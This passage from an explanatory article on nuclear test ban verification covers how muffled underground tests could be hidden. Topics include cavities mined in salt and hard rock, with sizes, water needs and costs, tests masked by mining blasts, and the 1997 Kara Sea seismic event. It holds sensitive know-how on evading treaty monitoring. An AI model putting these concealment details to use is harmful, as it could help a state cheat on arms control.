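The experiment matters more for muffled tests. At Azgir, about 7 tons of chemical explosive matched a fully decoupled 1 kt explosion. By that comparison, a decoupled test of about 240 tons could give a signal as strong as the one at Los Alamos. The test might be even harder to detect, because a muffled explosion at a new site would have no matching template.

The Council's case against hiding kiloton tests in earthquakes therefore still holds, but detection rates measured in quiet conditions overstate the chance of detecting small or muffled tests. Carmichael pointed to North Korea, where additional instruments have revealed more small earthquakes near test sites than seismologists knew of. The Seismological Society of America nevertheless considers an earthquake unlikely to hide a test completely, because monitors also look for other evidence, such as radioactive material in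 the air.

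## Finding or digging a cavity without being noticed

From the 1980s on, many American analysts thought that digging the cavity would give a muffled test away, because the work takes months or years and satellites can watch for it throughout. In *Geologic and Engineering Constraints on the Feasibility of Clandestine Nuclear Testing*, written for the US Geological Survey, Leith (2001) checked this argument against the mines, power stations and oil stores that engineers had built. He found many cavities large enough to muffle an explosion of several kilotons.

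### Why testers would choose salt

Salt withstands a sudden load about as well as concrete, but under steady pressure it flows slowly and closes its own cracks, which helps to keep radioactive gas in. It also dissolves in water. The best salt is in domes, which are usually 1 to 2 km wide and left most of their impurities behind as they rose. Bedded salt lies in layers between limestone, gypsum or shale, which makes a cavity harder to dig but not impossible. Leith cites a 335,000 cubic metre cavern in bedded salt in the United States.

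The cheapest way to make a large cavity in salt is solution mining. A crew drills a well, pumps in fresh water, and draws off the brine through a second pipe. A layer of light oil floats on top and keeps the water from dissolving the roof, so the operator can control the cavity's shape. The crew can work entirely from the surface and brings up almost no solid material.

In conventional mining, a crew sinks a shaft, cuts or blasts the salt, and hoists it to the surface. This is slower and more conspicuous than solution mining, but it leaves a cavity full of air. Solution mining leaves the cavity full of brine, which would carry the shock to the wall, so the tester has to pump the brine out.

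An abandoned salt mine would save the digging, but the pillars that hold up the roof might fail in the explosion, and old boreholes could let gas escape. American planners gave up on storing radioactive waste in a disused mine at Lyons, Kansas, partly because they could not account for all of its boreholes.

### A cavity for 5 kilotons

Fully decoupling a 5 kt explosion in salt at a depth of about 900 m requires a spherical cavity 73 m across, according to *Dealing with Evasive Underground Nuclear Testing* (2012), an appendix to the National Research Council's review of the test ban. Leith puts the diameter at 86 m. The table shows how much salt would have to be removed for each size and how much water that would take, using a salt density of 2.2 tonnes per cubic metre and the mining industry's rule that dissolving 1 cubic metre of salt takes 7 cubic metres of fresh water.

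| | 73 m sphere | 86 m sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 204,000 m³ | 333,000 m³ |
| Salt to remove | 450,000 tonnes | 730,000 tonnes |
| Fresh water | 1.4 million m³ | 2.3 million m³ |
| Brine, at most | 1.6 million m³ | 2.7 million m³ |
| Gas pressure from 5 kt, relative to the overburden pressure | 1.06 | 0.65 |

The larger figure is safer because the gas pressure in the smaller sphere would slightly exceed the overburden pressure, and decoupling in salt fades quickly beyond that point. The 73 m figure may be a mistake. The Council elsewhere gives a radius of 25 m for 1 kt, which scales to a diameter of 86 m for 5 kt. The Statue of Liberty, which Leith's study shows beside the cavity for scale, is 73 m tall with its pedestal.

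Neither sphere is large by commercial standards. A typical cavern in the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency oil store, is 61 m wide and 610 m tall and holds 10 million barrels, or 1.6 million cubic metres. The two largest caverns in one privately owned Texas dome hold 17 million cubic metres each. Storage caverns are usually tall and narrow, but the Soviet chemical explosions of 1960 suggest that this shape does not necessarily weaken the muffling. Leith proposes a cylinder 47 m wide and 189 m tall for a 5 kt explosion.

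The work would take two to three years. At Huntorf in Germany, engineers dissolved two caverns of 150,000 cubic metres in 14 months and took another 5 months to empty each one. A forecast for a 200,000 cubic metre gas store, almost exactly the size of the smaller sphere, allowed about 900 days for dissolving the salt and 200 for removing the brine. Over 900 days, the smaller sphere would need 18 litres of water a second and the larger one 30. A few good wells could supply that, and seawater would also work. In the dry parts of Iran, Pakistan, India and north-western China, the Council expects that getting even this much fresh water would be a major problem.

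### Keeping an empty cavity open

Salt flows faster as it gets deeper and hotter, and an empty cavity has nothing inside to support its walls. The Council puts the maximum depth for a stable air-filled cavity at 880 to 1,280 m, depending on the temperature and purity of the salt. It notes that operators have rarely pumped a very large cavern dry, and that the industry discourages or forbids doing so because the cavern could collapse.

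In response, Leith cites caverns that survived. Operators in Alabama left one without pressure for more than six months, and no rock fell from its roof. Another, at Bryan Mound in Texas, has a roof 366 m across and lost only about 4 percent of its volume in the 30 years after its owners abandoned it. The failures include a cavern at Kiel in Germany, where part of the roof fell when engineers pumped it out, and one in the United States, at a depth of 1,700 to 2,000 m, that shrank by 40 percent in two years.

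A tester needs the cavity for only a few months, so this record supports Leith, at least at moderate depths. The Bryan Mound cavern is about 550 m down, and the top of the Alabama one is at 457 m. Because the overburden pressure is lower at 550 m, a cavity for 5 kt would have to be about 1.6 times as large there as at 900 m. Deeper cavities have a worse record. In the 1980s the Soviet Union set off 15 nuclear explosions at 900 to 1,100 m in bedded salt near Astrakhan to make storage caverns, and most or all of these closed within several years. The Council's source for this is a letter Leith wrote eight months after his study.

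### Wide rooms in hard rock

A tester without a salt deposit has to dig in granite or similar rock. Deep rock carries the weight of everything above it, and when a crew digs some out, the load shifts to the roof and walls of the opening. Natural cracks, called joints, divide even good granite into blocks. A wider roof crosses more joints, so more blocks can slide out, and crews pin them in place with bolts and steel cables. Digging deeper squeezes the joints shut but raises the stress, which can approach the rock's strength. In one survey Leith cites, roofs without pillars spanned up to 35 m at depths of 150 to 750 m, but no more than 18 m at depths greater than 1,000 m.

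Leith assumes that a 5 kt test in granite needs a cavity of 164,500 cubic metres, equal to a sphere 68 m across. The widest man-made spans he found were both in Norway: 70 m in a copper mine and 61 m in an Olympic sports hall at Gjøvik. The hall is only 25 to 50 m underground. He therefore proposes a long room. A room eight times as long as it is wide would need a span of only 27 m, and hydroelectric companies have built rooms of that width and much larger volume at depths of 250 to 300 m.

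But that volume may be too small. The Council reports that John Murphy, one of the S-Cubed modellers, later concluded that granite needs about the same cavity radius as salt, which would double the required volume. The tester would then need a cavity with a span of 35 to 44 m, which Leith calls rare. Chemical explosions in hard rock have also given decoupling factors of only about 20 to 40. In the Council's view, a cautious cheater would count on a factor of no more than 10 to 20 and stay below half a kiloton.

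A cavity costs less to make in salt than in hard rock, but the difference shrinks when site costs are included. Leith estimates 600,000 dollars to dissolve a salt cavity for 5 kt, compared with about 12 million to excavate and support one in hard rock. But dissolving the salt was less than a tenth of the estimated cost of a new oil reserve site, where land, wells and pipelines brought the total to 21.80 dollars per cubic metre. At that rate, the salt cavity would cost about 7 million. A state that can afford nuclear weapons could pay for either.

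### What satellites and informants could notice

A monitor has several things to look for:

- Drilling rigs, pumps, tanks and ponds are easy to photograph from above, and large tanks and ponds stand out at the Bryan Mound oil reserve. At a gas store in Boling, Texas, however, a wellhead may be the only visible sign of two caverns of about 400,000 cubic metres each.
- Brine could kill vegetation or fill conspicuous ponds. Operators usually inject it into salty rock layers deep underground or discharge it at sea, where it is hard to notice.
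- Spoil from hard rock is much harder to hide. Leith's 5 kt room would produce about 440,000 tonnes. If broken rock takes up half as much space again, a heap 10 m high would cover 2.5 hectares.
- Roads and traffic would show up in repeated satellite images. Removing that much rock in 20-tonne lorries takes about 22,000 trips.
- Power would reveal little in the case of salt. Lifting 204,000 cubic metres of brine from 900 m takes about 2 × 10¹² joules, or a steady 120 kilowatts for seven months, which diesel generators could supply.
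- Specialised machines, such as the multi-armed rigs that drill large tunnels, would have to be imported by many countries, and Leith suggests watching the market for them.
- Sinking ground is detectable by satellites that compare radar images taken at different times. But a 200,000 cubic metre cavity that shrank by 1 percent would lower the ground by less than a millimetre on average, if the sinking spread over a circle 900 m in radius.

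Miners, drillers, weapons scientists and the officials who receive the results would also all have to keep quiet. The Council adds that a tester would want to avoid regions with a civil war or a hostile ethnic group. A tester could reduce the risk of a leak by telling the drillers that the cavern was for storing gas, since the work is the same until someone orders the cavern emptied.

### Whether ordinary industry gives cover

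Leith thinks a tester might not need to hide the digging. Oil and gas often collect around salt domes, so drilling rigs and pipes are common there. He worries most about existing gas or compressed-air stores, because an operator can empty them quickly without visible evidence. In hard rock, a working mine already has shafts, lorries and spoil heaps, and would offset part of the cost.

This cover would explain the cavity better than it would explain the seismic signal from a test. By Murphy and Barker's estimates, a fully decoupled 5 kt test in rock that carries P-waves well would have a magnitude of about 3.1. The Council points out that salt miners do not use large explosive charges and that earthquakes are very rare in most areas of thick salt, including those of Russia, Kazakhstan and the US Gulf coast. A magnitude 3 event there would lead analysts to look closely at any gas store nearby.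 Leith replies that an oil company could blame a small signal on exploration blasts or rock fracturing, and that moving salt domes can cause earthquakes above magnitude 3. The excuse would be most convincing in Iran, which has both salt and frequent earthquakes, but much of the country is short of water.

Leith concludes that monitoring networks limit a cheater more than engineering does. His evidence supports this for salt, where a test of a few kilotons would need a cavity no larger than many that companies already own. The evidence is weaker for hard rock, because the excavated rock would have to be hidden and the cavity size needed is uncertain. Nearly all his examples come from projects that nobody tried to hide, so they show that engineers can build such cavities, but not that they can do it secretly. He discusses concealment only briefly. No country is known to have conducted a decoupled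 nuclear test in a cavity it had mined in salt.

### Reusing the cavities of old explosions

A tester could avoid mining by using a cavity left by an earlier nuclear explosion, as the Americans did for STERLING and the Soviets did at Azgir. Such cavities soon collapse in most rock, but they can stay open for years in salt.

A nuclear explosion leaves a cavity too small to hide a second explosion of the same size. SALMON opened about 3,700 cubic metres per kiloton, while STERLING, which was almost fully decoupled, had 51,000 cubic metres per kiloton. The first explosion therefore has to be about 14 times as powerful as the one it will hide. Leith's cavity sizes raise this ratio to 18, and the Council gives a range of 14 to 20. Sykes calculated a ratio of 25 for the SALMON cavity under the stricter Latter criterion. By the Council's range, hiding a 5 kt test would first take a coupled explosion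 of 70 to 100 kt to make the cavity, which is too large to fire in secret.

Therefore, only cavities made before a ban are useful, and the United States knows where they are. The Council counts eight cavities left by Soviet explosions that could fully decouple tests of 1 kt or more, with a maximum of 4.2 kt. They are all at Azgir in Kazakhstan or near Bukhara in Uzbekistan. Azgir has the most capacity because the Soviet Union fired its largest explosions in salt there, which Sykes estimated at up to 110 kt. Russia lost control of these sites when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and the cavities on its own territory are suitable only for tests of 0.5 to 0.9 kt or less.

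Even eight may be too many, because Sykes thought that the salt had closed the cavity near Bukhara soon after the explosion there. Soviet engineers had set off that explosion at a depth of 2.5 km to put out a burning well. Earthquakes are very rare at all the known sites, so a monitor would treat any seismic event there as suspicious.

### Which countries have salt

The world's largest group of salt domes lies north of the Caspian Sea, mostly in Kazakhstan and partly in Russia. Leith surveyed the nuclear-armed states and some others that worried American officials, and graded their salt deposits by how much opportunity they offer for solution mining:

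- Widespread: China, France, Iran, Iraq, Russia and the United States
- Limited: Pakistan and the United Kingdom
- Very limited: India, Israel and Libya
- None known: North Korea

A state may have salt deposits but none at the site where it tests its weapons. The Council finds no salt thick enough for decoupling at Novaya Zemlya in Russia, Lop Nor in China, Pokharan in India, Pakistan's two test sites or the former French site in the Pacific. A cavity dug at Lop Nor, for example, would have to be in hard rock. To use salt, these states would have to move the bomb, the instruments and the crew to a place with no history of weapons testing.

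## Passing off a test as a mining blast, from the 1980s on

Even a small seismic event would make analysts suspicious in a quiet salt region, but explosions are routine in a mining district. The National Research Council reports that the largest industrial countries use megatons of chemical explosive a year. Every day, mines in the United States set off about 30 blasts of more than 50 tons. They also set off several of around a kiloton each month, and some blasts exceed 10 kilotons. In the early 1990s, test ban experts worried that so many explosions would overwhelm the monitors.

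A tester could fire a bomb at the same moment as a large mine blast so that the blast covers the bomb's signal, a method called mine masking. The tester could also announce a large chemical explosion and set off a nuclear one instead, or muffle the bomb in a cavity under a mine and hope that analysts take the weak signal for ordinary blasting.

### Why a mine blast looks small

Mines use explosives to break rock, and energy that shakes the ground is wasted. In a technique called ripple firing, crews drill rows of holes, fill them with explosive, and fire the charges in sequence, fractions of a second apart. Almost all industrial blasts above 1 ton are ripple-fired, usually with less than 100 kg in each charge. The largest blasts last tens of seconds.

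Because the charges explode at different times, their waves partly cancel. Postema (1996), in *Discrimination between quarry blasts and micro-earthquakes using spectral analysis*, derives the size of this effect. If N equal charges explode Δt seconds apart, their combined signal at frequency f is stronger than that of one charge by the factor

H = | sin(πNfΔt) / sin(πfΔt) |

Jarpe, Moran and colleagues (1996), in *Implications of Mining Practices in an Open-Pit Gold Mine*, collected blasting logs from a pit near Carlin, Nevada. One 58-ton blast went off in 40 steps, 65 milliseconds apart, with about 1.5 tons in each. At 1 Hz, H is 4.7, so the whole blast should look like a single charge of about 7 tons, which is 4.7 times the charge in one step.

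The actual signal is usually even weaker, because the charges lie near the surface and much of their energy goes into breaking rock. A 1998 survey of blasting in the former Soviet Union, cited by the National Research Council, found signals typically 30 to 100 times weaker than those from a single charge of the same total size. At a few mines the signals were only about 3 times weaker, even for blasts of several hundred tons.

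Ripple firing also leaves a pattern in the spectrum that a single explosion does not produce. When f is a multiple of 1/Δt, all the waves arrive in step and H rises to N, so the spectrum has regularly spaced peaks. Seismologists began to find these peaks in recordings of mine blasts in the late 1980s. With delays of 65 milliseconds, they are at about 15 Hz, 31 Hz and so on. They last through the whole signal, including the coda, and appear as bands on a plot of frequency against time.

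The pattern is often hard to see. According to Postema, the delays are usually 10 to 70 milliseconds, which puts the first peak between 14 and 100 Hz. A station that records only up to 20 Hz will miss the pattern if the delays are shorter than 50 milliseconds. Irregular delays can also blur or remove it. In a trial on 44 earthquakes and explosions in Israel, Postema's method classified 24 correctly, left 18 undecided and got 2 wrong.

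### A bomb inside a mine blast

Seismologists added recordings of single explosions to recordings of real mine blasts to find out how large a bomb such a blast could hide. They found that the P-waves of a ripple-fired blast, in which the charges go off in sequence, are only about as strong as those from one of its charges, but last longer. A bomb releases all its energy at once, so it stands out unless it is very small. A 1993 study by A. T. Smith concluded that a single deep explosion should not exceed about 10 percent of the total explosive to stay hidden.

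The size of the nuclear test a state could hide this way therefore depends on the size of the mining blast. The National Research Council searched the CTBTO's bulletin for 2007 and 2008 for mining regions that produce seismic events above magnitude 3.5. It found six, which stood out because all their events took place in daylight.

| Region | Main product | Events in two years | Largest mb |
|---|---|---|---|
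| Wyoming, United States | Coal | 250 | 3.9 |
| Siberia, Russia | Various | 157 | 3.9 |
| South-western Russia | Coal | 34 | 3.6 |
| Eastern Australia | Coal | 33 | 4.0 |
| Zouirat, Mauritania | Iron | 22 | 3.7 |
| Northern Kazakhstan | Various | 12 | 3.5 |

These magnitudes may be too high, since most come from a single station. The Council equates magnitude 3.9 with a coupled nuclear explosion of about 200 tons in a geologically stable region and perhaps 600 tons in an active one. It estimates that a large mine blast could mask an explosion ten percent that size, or 20 to 60 tons.

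In its summary, however, the Council puts the limit at "a few hundred tons", probably because it applies the 10 percent to the weight of explosive in a blast of several kilotons. That limit seems too high. If ripple firing weakens the signal of a 5 kt blast by a factor of 30, the signal is about as strong as that of a single 170-ton chemical charge. A 500-ton nuclear explosion (10 percent of 5 kt) would shake the ground about as much as 250 tons of chemical explosive, so its signal would be stronger than that of the blast meant to hide it.

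The largest mining blasts take place in surface mines, but a bomb has to be deep underground to keep its radioactive gas from escaping. Deep mines rarely fire more than 10 tons of explosives at once, because the vibration could damage their tunnels. The tester would therefore need a large surface mine with deep workings beneath it. The Council thinks thousands of people could be involved.

Surface blasts also send infrasound through the air, while a deep, well-contained explosion does not. Analysts may be able to estimate how much of the explosion was underground by comparing the infrasound with the seismic signal. If the mine blasts regularly, they can also compare the signal with the record of its earlier explosions. A summary on mining and the test ban published by the National Academies calls this record the mine's "fingerprint".

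A tester could hardly use a mine collapse as cover, because nobody can predict when one will happen or how strong it will be. Collapses can still cause false alarms, as two did at first in 1995, because their surface waves were weak, like an explosion's. Seismologists have since learned to recognise a collapse by the direction of the first motion, because the rock moves inward instead of outward.

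### The chemical kiloton of 1993

A state that announces a chemical explosion can let others detect its nuclear test, as long as the signal looks chemical. On 22 September 1993, the US Department of Energy tested whether seismologists could tell the difference by carrying out the Non-Proliferation Experiment in Nevada. According to *Comparison of chemical and nuclear explosions*, the charge was 1,290 tonnes of blasting agent with an energy of about 1.1 kt, 389 m under Rainier Mesa. Fyen and Mykkeltveit (1993), in *Observations at NORSAR of the 22 September 1993 NPE/CKE explosion*, note that the explosion was very close to the sites of several earlier nuclear explosions, so seismologists could compare the signals with little effect from differences in the rock.

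The explosion looked like a nuclear test of about twice its yield. *Regional seismic observations of the Non-Proliferation Experiment at the Livermore NTS Network* gives magnitudes of 4.16 and 4.59 on two scales based on different regional waves, which correspond to nuclear explosions of 2.3 and 2.2 kt. Murphy and Barker cite a comparison with nearby nuclear explosions that found no significant difference in the source of the waves at any frequency from 0.36 to 100 Hz.

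The chemical charge near the STERLING cavity had stood out because its S-waves were stronger, but Murphy and Barker could not rule out that the rock caused the difference. The 1993 result is better evidence. It means a state could announce a 1 kt chemical explosion, set off a 2 kt nuclear one instead, and leave no clear sign of the switch in the seismic record.

Visitors to the site before the blast could discover that a nuclear device had replaced the chemical explosive, because 1,290 tonnes of explosive would fill about 65 lorries carrying 20 tonnes each, while a nuclear device might need only one. A state could refuse the visit, but that would arouse suspicion because a single buried charge of a kiloton has little use in mining.

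The Soviet Union set off nuclear explosions in working mines, though not to test this scheme. On 4 September 1972 it set off a 2.1 kt explosion on the Kola Peninsula, which 47 stations recorded at magnitude 4.6. On 16 September 1979 it set off a 0.3 kt explosion in a coal mine at Yunokommunarsk in Ukraine. In 1995 the analyst L. Turnbull, who thinks cavities could hide tests well above 1 kt, called both explosions evasive. The National Research Council replies that instruments detected both.

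That settles the 1972 case, but the reply is weaker for the 1979 explosion. *The New York Times* reported it only in 1992, and the Council's evidence of detection is a 1993 study that found the signal in old recordings from the NORSAR array in Norway and calculated a magnitude of 3.3. Finding a signal when the date and place are already known is much easier than identifying it as nuclear at the time. The Council expects that modern stations would record such an explosion far better.

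### A cavity under a working mine

If the bomb is in a cavity, the mine blast needed to explain its signal is much smaller. Seven tons of chemical explosive fired without delays would match the signal of a fully decoupled 1 kt test at Azgir, and about 70 tons would match 10 kt. Murphy and Barker note that mines rarely fire such charges, so they also estimated how much ripple-fired explosive would be needed.

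They compared three blasts of 12, 27 and 70 tons, at two mines about 600 km south-west of Azgir, with Azgir recordings scaled to a decoupled one-kiloton test. On average, a ripple-fired blast of 70 to 100 tons gave as strong a signal as the decoupled test, but individual estimates ranged from 40 to 170 tons. They concluded that a completely reliable network would have to identify undelayed charges above 5 tons and ripple-fired blasts above 50 tons. The United States alone has about 11,000 blasts a year above 50 tons.

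At some mines, however, the test would be too strong to pass for a mining blast. The Carlin pit fired blasts of 25 to 150 tons two or three times a week. Of the 61 blasts that Jarpe and colleagues could measure, only seven exceeded magnitude 1.5. They estimated that a 1 kt test muffled by a factor of 50 would have a magnitude of 2.1. A tester would have to know how strongly a particular mine's blasts shake the ground, which at Carlin could not be predicted from the amount of explosive.

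The usual ways of identifying explosions did not help Murphy and Barker much. None of their three mine blasts showed consistent bands in the spectrum, perhaps because the delays between charges were too short. At some distances, the ratio of P-waves to S-waves was also similar for the mine blasts and the nuclear tests. Three blasts are a small sample, and the old paper recordings from Azgir were reliable only up to about 10 Hz, but the results still count against any claim that seismologists can always recognise a ripple-fired blast.

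Jarpe and colleagues at Livermore then simulated the combined scheme on a computer. They took a recording of the 1993 one-kiloton chemical explosion, made 85 km away, divided it by 100 to imitate a decoupled test, and added it to the Carlin recordings. One method had recognised all 70 blasts as ripple-fired before the signal was added. With the signal added, it rejected 33 of them, which would have alerted an analyst. A second method had recognised 39 blasts and rejected 16 after the change.

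The study calls the methods "generally capable" of spotting the hidden test, but both missed it more than half the time. A real test might be even harder to find. The 1 kt chemical explosion produced a signal like that of a nuclear explosion of more than 2 kt, so a hundredth of that signal corresponds to a 1 kt nuclear test muffled by a factor of about 45. If the test were muffled by STERLING's factor of 72, its signal would be more than a third weaker.

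In the experiment, adding the hidden test barely changed the magnitudes of three sample blasts, which were between 1.6 and 2.0. This is puzzling because a hundredth of a magnitude 4.16 signal has a magnitude of 2.16, so the test should have been stronger than any of the blasts.

Even at these detection rates, the scheme is risky for a state that needs more than one test. If each test has a 53 percent chance of getting past the first method, the chance that three in a row all get past it is 15 percent.

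### Notices, calibration shots and visits

Other states can rule out many mining blasts as nuclear tests if the mines report them. Open Nuclear Network (2024) lists voluntary confidence-building measures as part of the CTBT's verification system, alongside monitoring stations and on-site inspections. Under the treaty text published by the CTBTO (2023), states should voluntarily report any single chemical explosion of 300 tonnes or more, if possible in advance. They can also invite foreign experts to visit the sites.

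Another measure is the calibration shot, a chemical explosion whose time, place and size are known. It shows how fast the local rock carries seismic waves and how much it weakens them. Seismologists can then locate later events more accurately and avoid mistakes like the one that gave GNOME an estimated depth of 130 km. Information from mines can serve the same purpose.

Some states have disclosed more about their blasts than others. Since the late 1990s, the US Geological Survey has published a list of American mine blasts that show up on seismometers. Russia and China have provided information about particular large blasts. A Canadian law would require notice of explosions of 300 tonnes or more, but Department of Justice Canada marks that provision as not in force.

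The 300-tonne threshold for notices is too high to help against decoupled tests. By Murphy and Barker's figures, a chemical charge of that size, fired all at once, would produce the same seismic signal as a decoupled nuclear explosion of about 40 kt. A mine could fire 7 tons, enough to match a decoupled explosion of 1 kt, without giving notice. Notices are more useful against a large blast meant to mask a test, or a nuclear explosion that a state passes off as a chemical one, especially if visitors can watch the crew load the charge.

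### The mine that gives up ripple firing

Jarpe and colleagues describe how a state could use inspections to help hide nuclear tests. The state opens a mine in a remote area and fires the charges all at once so that the signals look suspicious. Other states demand an inspection, and the inspectors find a real mine and no sign of a nuclear test. Once other states trust the mine, the state occasionally replaces a chemical blast with a muffled nuclear one.

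Analysts would then expect a single sudden explosion from that mine, so the missing bands in the spectrum would not suggest a nuclear test. The Livermore team thought the scheme might work for tests of 10 kt or more, limited mainly by the size of cavity the state could find or build. The state could also rehearse with chemical explosives in the cavity.

The upper figure looks too optimistic. In salt, a 10 kt test needs a cavity about 108 m across, and the mine would have to fire undelayed charges of around 70 tons regularly. The National Research Council regards blasts above 10 tons as unusual in deep mines, and a 10-ton blast would mask a test of only about 1.4 kt. If the mine fired its chemical charges near the surface, they would produce infrasound that the deep nuclear tests would not. Blasts that shake the ground unusually strongly for their size are also becoming rarer as mines modernise,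 so a new mine that relied on them would keep attracting attention after its first inspection.

For a test of about 1 kt, the scheme's defenders have a better case. The Council relies mainly on the difficulty of building the cavity, containing the gas and keeping the work secret, and offers no seismic method that would reliably expose such a test at a mine of this kind. Murphy and Barker likewise concluded that where mines fire undelayed charges of about 10 tons underground, monitors may need on-site inspections and non-seismic evidence.

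## The Kara Sea event of August 1997

Non-seismic evidence can also mislead a monitor. In the summer of 1997, American satellites photographed unusual activity at Russia's nuclear test site on Novaya Zemlya, a pair of Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested bombs underground from 1964 to 1990. At 02:11 Greenwich time on 16 August, seismometers recorded a small event nearby. Russia had signed the CTBT eleven months earlier, and some American officials concluded that it was already cheating.

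### The first readings

A prototype of the CTBTO's data centre, then in Arlington, Virginia, automatically located the event in the Kara Sea, east of Novaya Zemlya, about an hour after it happened (Richards and Kim, *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, 1997). The centre had no data from its best station for the region, the ARCESS array in northern Norway, because a power surge had put it out of action. Only three of the network's primary stations detected the event, according to *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997) by Frode Ringdal, who directed the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR.

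The centre's bulletin gave a magnitude of 3.9, the average of two stations. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, explains why this was too high in Sykes (1997), *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating*. The old rock between Novaya Zemlya and Scandinavia carries P-waves unusually well, so Scandinavian stations record strong signals. When an event is large, readings from the rest of the world bring the average down. Only the most sensitive stations detect a small event, and the centre did not correct for this. Sykes compared the signals at three Scandinavian stations with those from a nearby earthquake in 1986 and got a magnitude of 3.25. NORSAR estimated 3.5.

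The magnitude estimate affected how alarming the event looked. Sykes calculated that a coupled nuclear explosion of magnitude 3.25 would have a yield of about 50 tons, well below what a reliable test of a modern weapon's first stage requires. If the signal is proportional to the yield, a magnitude of 3.9 would mean about 220 tons. Pentagon officials told the press that the yield was between 100 and 1,000 tons.

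### How the suspicion reached the press

On 21 August Ringdal faxed Ralph Alewine, who headed the Pentagon's nuclear treaty office, that the event was offshore and at least 100 km from the test site. On 28 August *The Washington Times* reported that officials suspected a Russian test and quoted Alewine on a "seismic event with explosive characteristics". CIA analysts had at first told senior officials that the event was a nuclear explosion, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL.

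Much of the suspicion came from activity at the test site. Press reports described trucks, helicopters, and technicians plugging holes and stringing cables. Russian officials said they were preparing or conducting subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives blow nuclear material apart without starting a chain reaction. The treaty allows these experiments, and the United States conducted two of its own in 1997. Sykes thought such experiments probably needed much the same equipment as a nuclear test, which would make the two hard to tell apart from above.

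The seismic arguments in the newspaper were weak. A Pentagon official said that the waves had begun too sharply for an earthquake, but earthquakes also produce sharp waves in some directions. The newspaper also reported that monitoring equipment had indicated a depth of zero, which did not fit an underwater earthquake, but analysts had set the depth to zero because no station was close enough to measure it. This is common practice for small, shallow events.

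Russian officials correctly denied that the event was a nuclear test, but they contradicted each other about whether the test site was still in use. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, reported that Viktor Mikhailov, the minister of atomic energy, called the event an ordinary earthquake and said the site "was closed down". His ministry's spokesman told the Norwegian environmental group Bellona (1997) that current activities at the site complied with the treaty, and gave the event's magnitude as 1 to 2, far below any seismologist's estimate.

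### Locating the event at sea

The simplest evidence of the event's location came from KEV, a station in northern Finland that was not part of the IMS but had recorded Soviet tests. On this path, the gap between P-wave and S-wave arrivals grows by about 1 second every 10 km. Richards and Kim found that the gap was about 8 seconds longer than for the last Soviet test, on 24 October 1990, so the event was about 80 km farther from KEV than the test had been. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event*, a Los Alamos report, added a station on Spitsbergen and reached a similar result, placing the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 km south-east of the test site.

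Schweitzer and Kennett later collected records from many more stations and recalculated the location in *Comparison of location procedures* (2002). The table gives each estimate's distance from a small Soviet nuclear test in 1984, using the position for that test in Ringdal's *Seismic monitoring of the Barents/Kara sea region* (1998).

| Estimate | Position | Distance from the 1984 test |
|---|---|---|
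| Data centre, automatic | 72.79° N, 57.37° E | 103 km |
| Data centre, after review | 72.65° N, 57.35° E | 113 km |
| NORSAR, 1997 | 72.51° N, 57.55° E | 129 km |
| Schweitzer and Kennett, 2002 | 72.33° N, 57.62° E | 145 km |

The data centre was overconfident about its reviewed location. Its error ellipse should have had a 90 percent chance of containing the event and was no larger than a circle 7.5 km in radius, yet the 2002 location is 36 km away. The centre had used only P-waves, because its standard travel times did not fit S-waves in this region. Ringdal recalls that the centre's initial analysis had not ruled out a location on land. Richards and Kim reply that the error ellipses from different models of the Earth's structure all lay entirely at sea.

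Richards and Kim, who also worked at Columbia, argued that a nuclear test offshore, in water about 400 m deep, was not credible without other evidence, such as underwater sound, radioactivity or a vast drilling operation. The US Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests also examined the event in a classified study, which Sykes dates to 4 September. The study found that the event was most likely a small earthquake about 130 km from the test site, as Nilsen (1997) reported for Bellona.

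### The dispute over the P/S ratio

Seismologists disagreed about whether the recordings alone proved that the event was an earthquake. Richards and Kim compared KEV's recording of the event with its recordings of Soviet nuclear tests. They found that the event had a clearly lower ratio of P-waves to S-waves (the P/S ratio), as expected from an earthquake. British seismologists got a similar result at KEV and at another Finnish station, and the Los Alamos report found the same at frequencies above 4 Hz.

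In *P/S ratios for seismic events near Novaya Zemlya*, Ringdal (1997) objected that the nuclear tests in this comparison had produced signals about a hundred times stronger than the 1997 event. In NORSAR's recordings of small and large tests at the site, the P/S ratio rose steadily with magnitude, so a low ratio might mean only that the event was small. The ratio also did little to distinguish an earthquake from a nuclear test of similar size. Ringdal compared the 1986 earthquake with a 1977 nuclear test at five NORSAR seismometers. The earthquake's ratios were only slightly lower on average, and at one seismometer its ratio was higher. In 1998 he reported that two seismometers less than 30 km apart gave ratios that differed by a factor of 4 for the 1972 Soviet explosion on the Kola Peninsula.

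Ringdal's objection may not hold above 3 Hz. NORSAR is so far from Novaya Zemlya that it records almost no high frequencies from there, so he could not establish whether the ratio also depends on size at those frequencies. A study of Central Asia that he cites found the ratio effective above 4 Hz but poor below it. The higher-frequency evidence therefore favours an earthquake, but KEV had no recording of a nuclear test as small as the 1997 event for comparison.

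### The second event

NORSAR's analysts then searched the Spitsbergen recordings by eye and found a second event of magnitude 2.6 at the same place, a little over four hours after the first. Some weeks later they obtained data from Amderma, a Russian station on the mainland coast south of Novaya Zemlya. The two events looked very similar in the Amderma data, except that the second was about a tenth as strong.

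Richards and Kim interpreted the second event as an aftershock. Earthquakes commonly have aftershocks, but any from a small nuclear explosion at Novaya Zemlya would be too weak to detect. Ringdal was more cautious. He thought several aftershocks would be the best sign of an earthquake, but his team found no others in the following two weeks.

Once it was clear that the event had been at sea, some people who still suspected Russia turned to evasion scenarios. In one, Russia had fired a small bomb at the test site immediately after the earthquake. By Filson's figures, an earthquake has to be at least 1.4 magnitude units larger than an explosion to hide it for two minutes, so this one could have hidden an explosion of about magnitude 2.1. By Richards and Kim's conversion, that is roughly 6 tons if the explosion was coupled. In the other, Russia had placed two bombs in holes in the seabed and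 fired them four hours apart. This would explain the similar signals, but nobody had produced evidence of the drilling operation it would require.

The data centre's bulletin omitted the second event because too few stations had detected it. Gibbons and Ringdal later recovered it by waveform correlation, using the first event as the template (*Detecting the aftershock of the 16 August 1997 Kara Sea event*, 2005). Ringdal (2006) reports that the method works for this event even at NORSAR, more than 2,300 km away.

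### The official change of position

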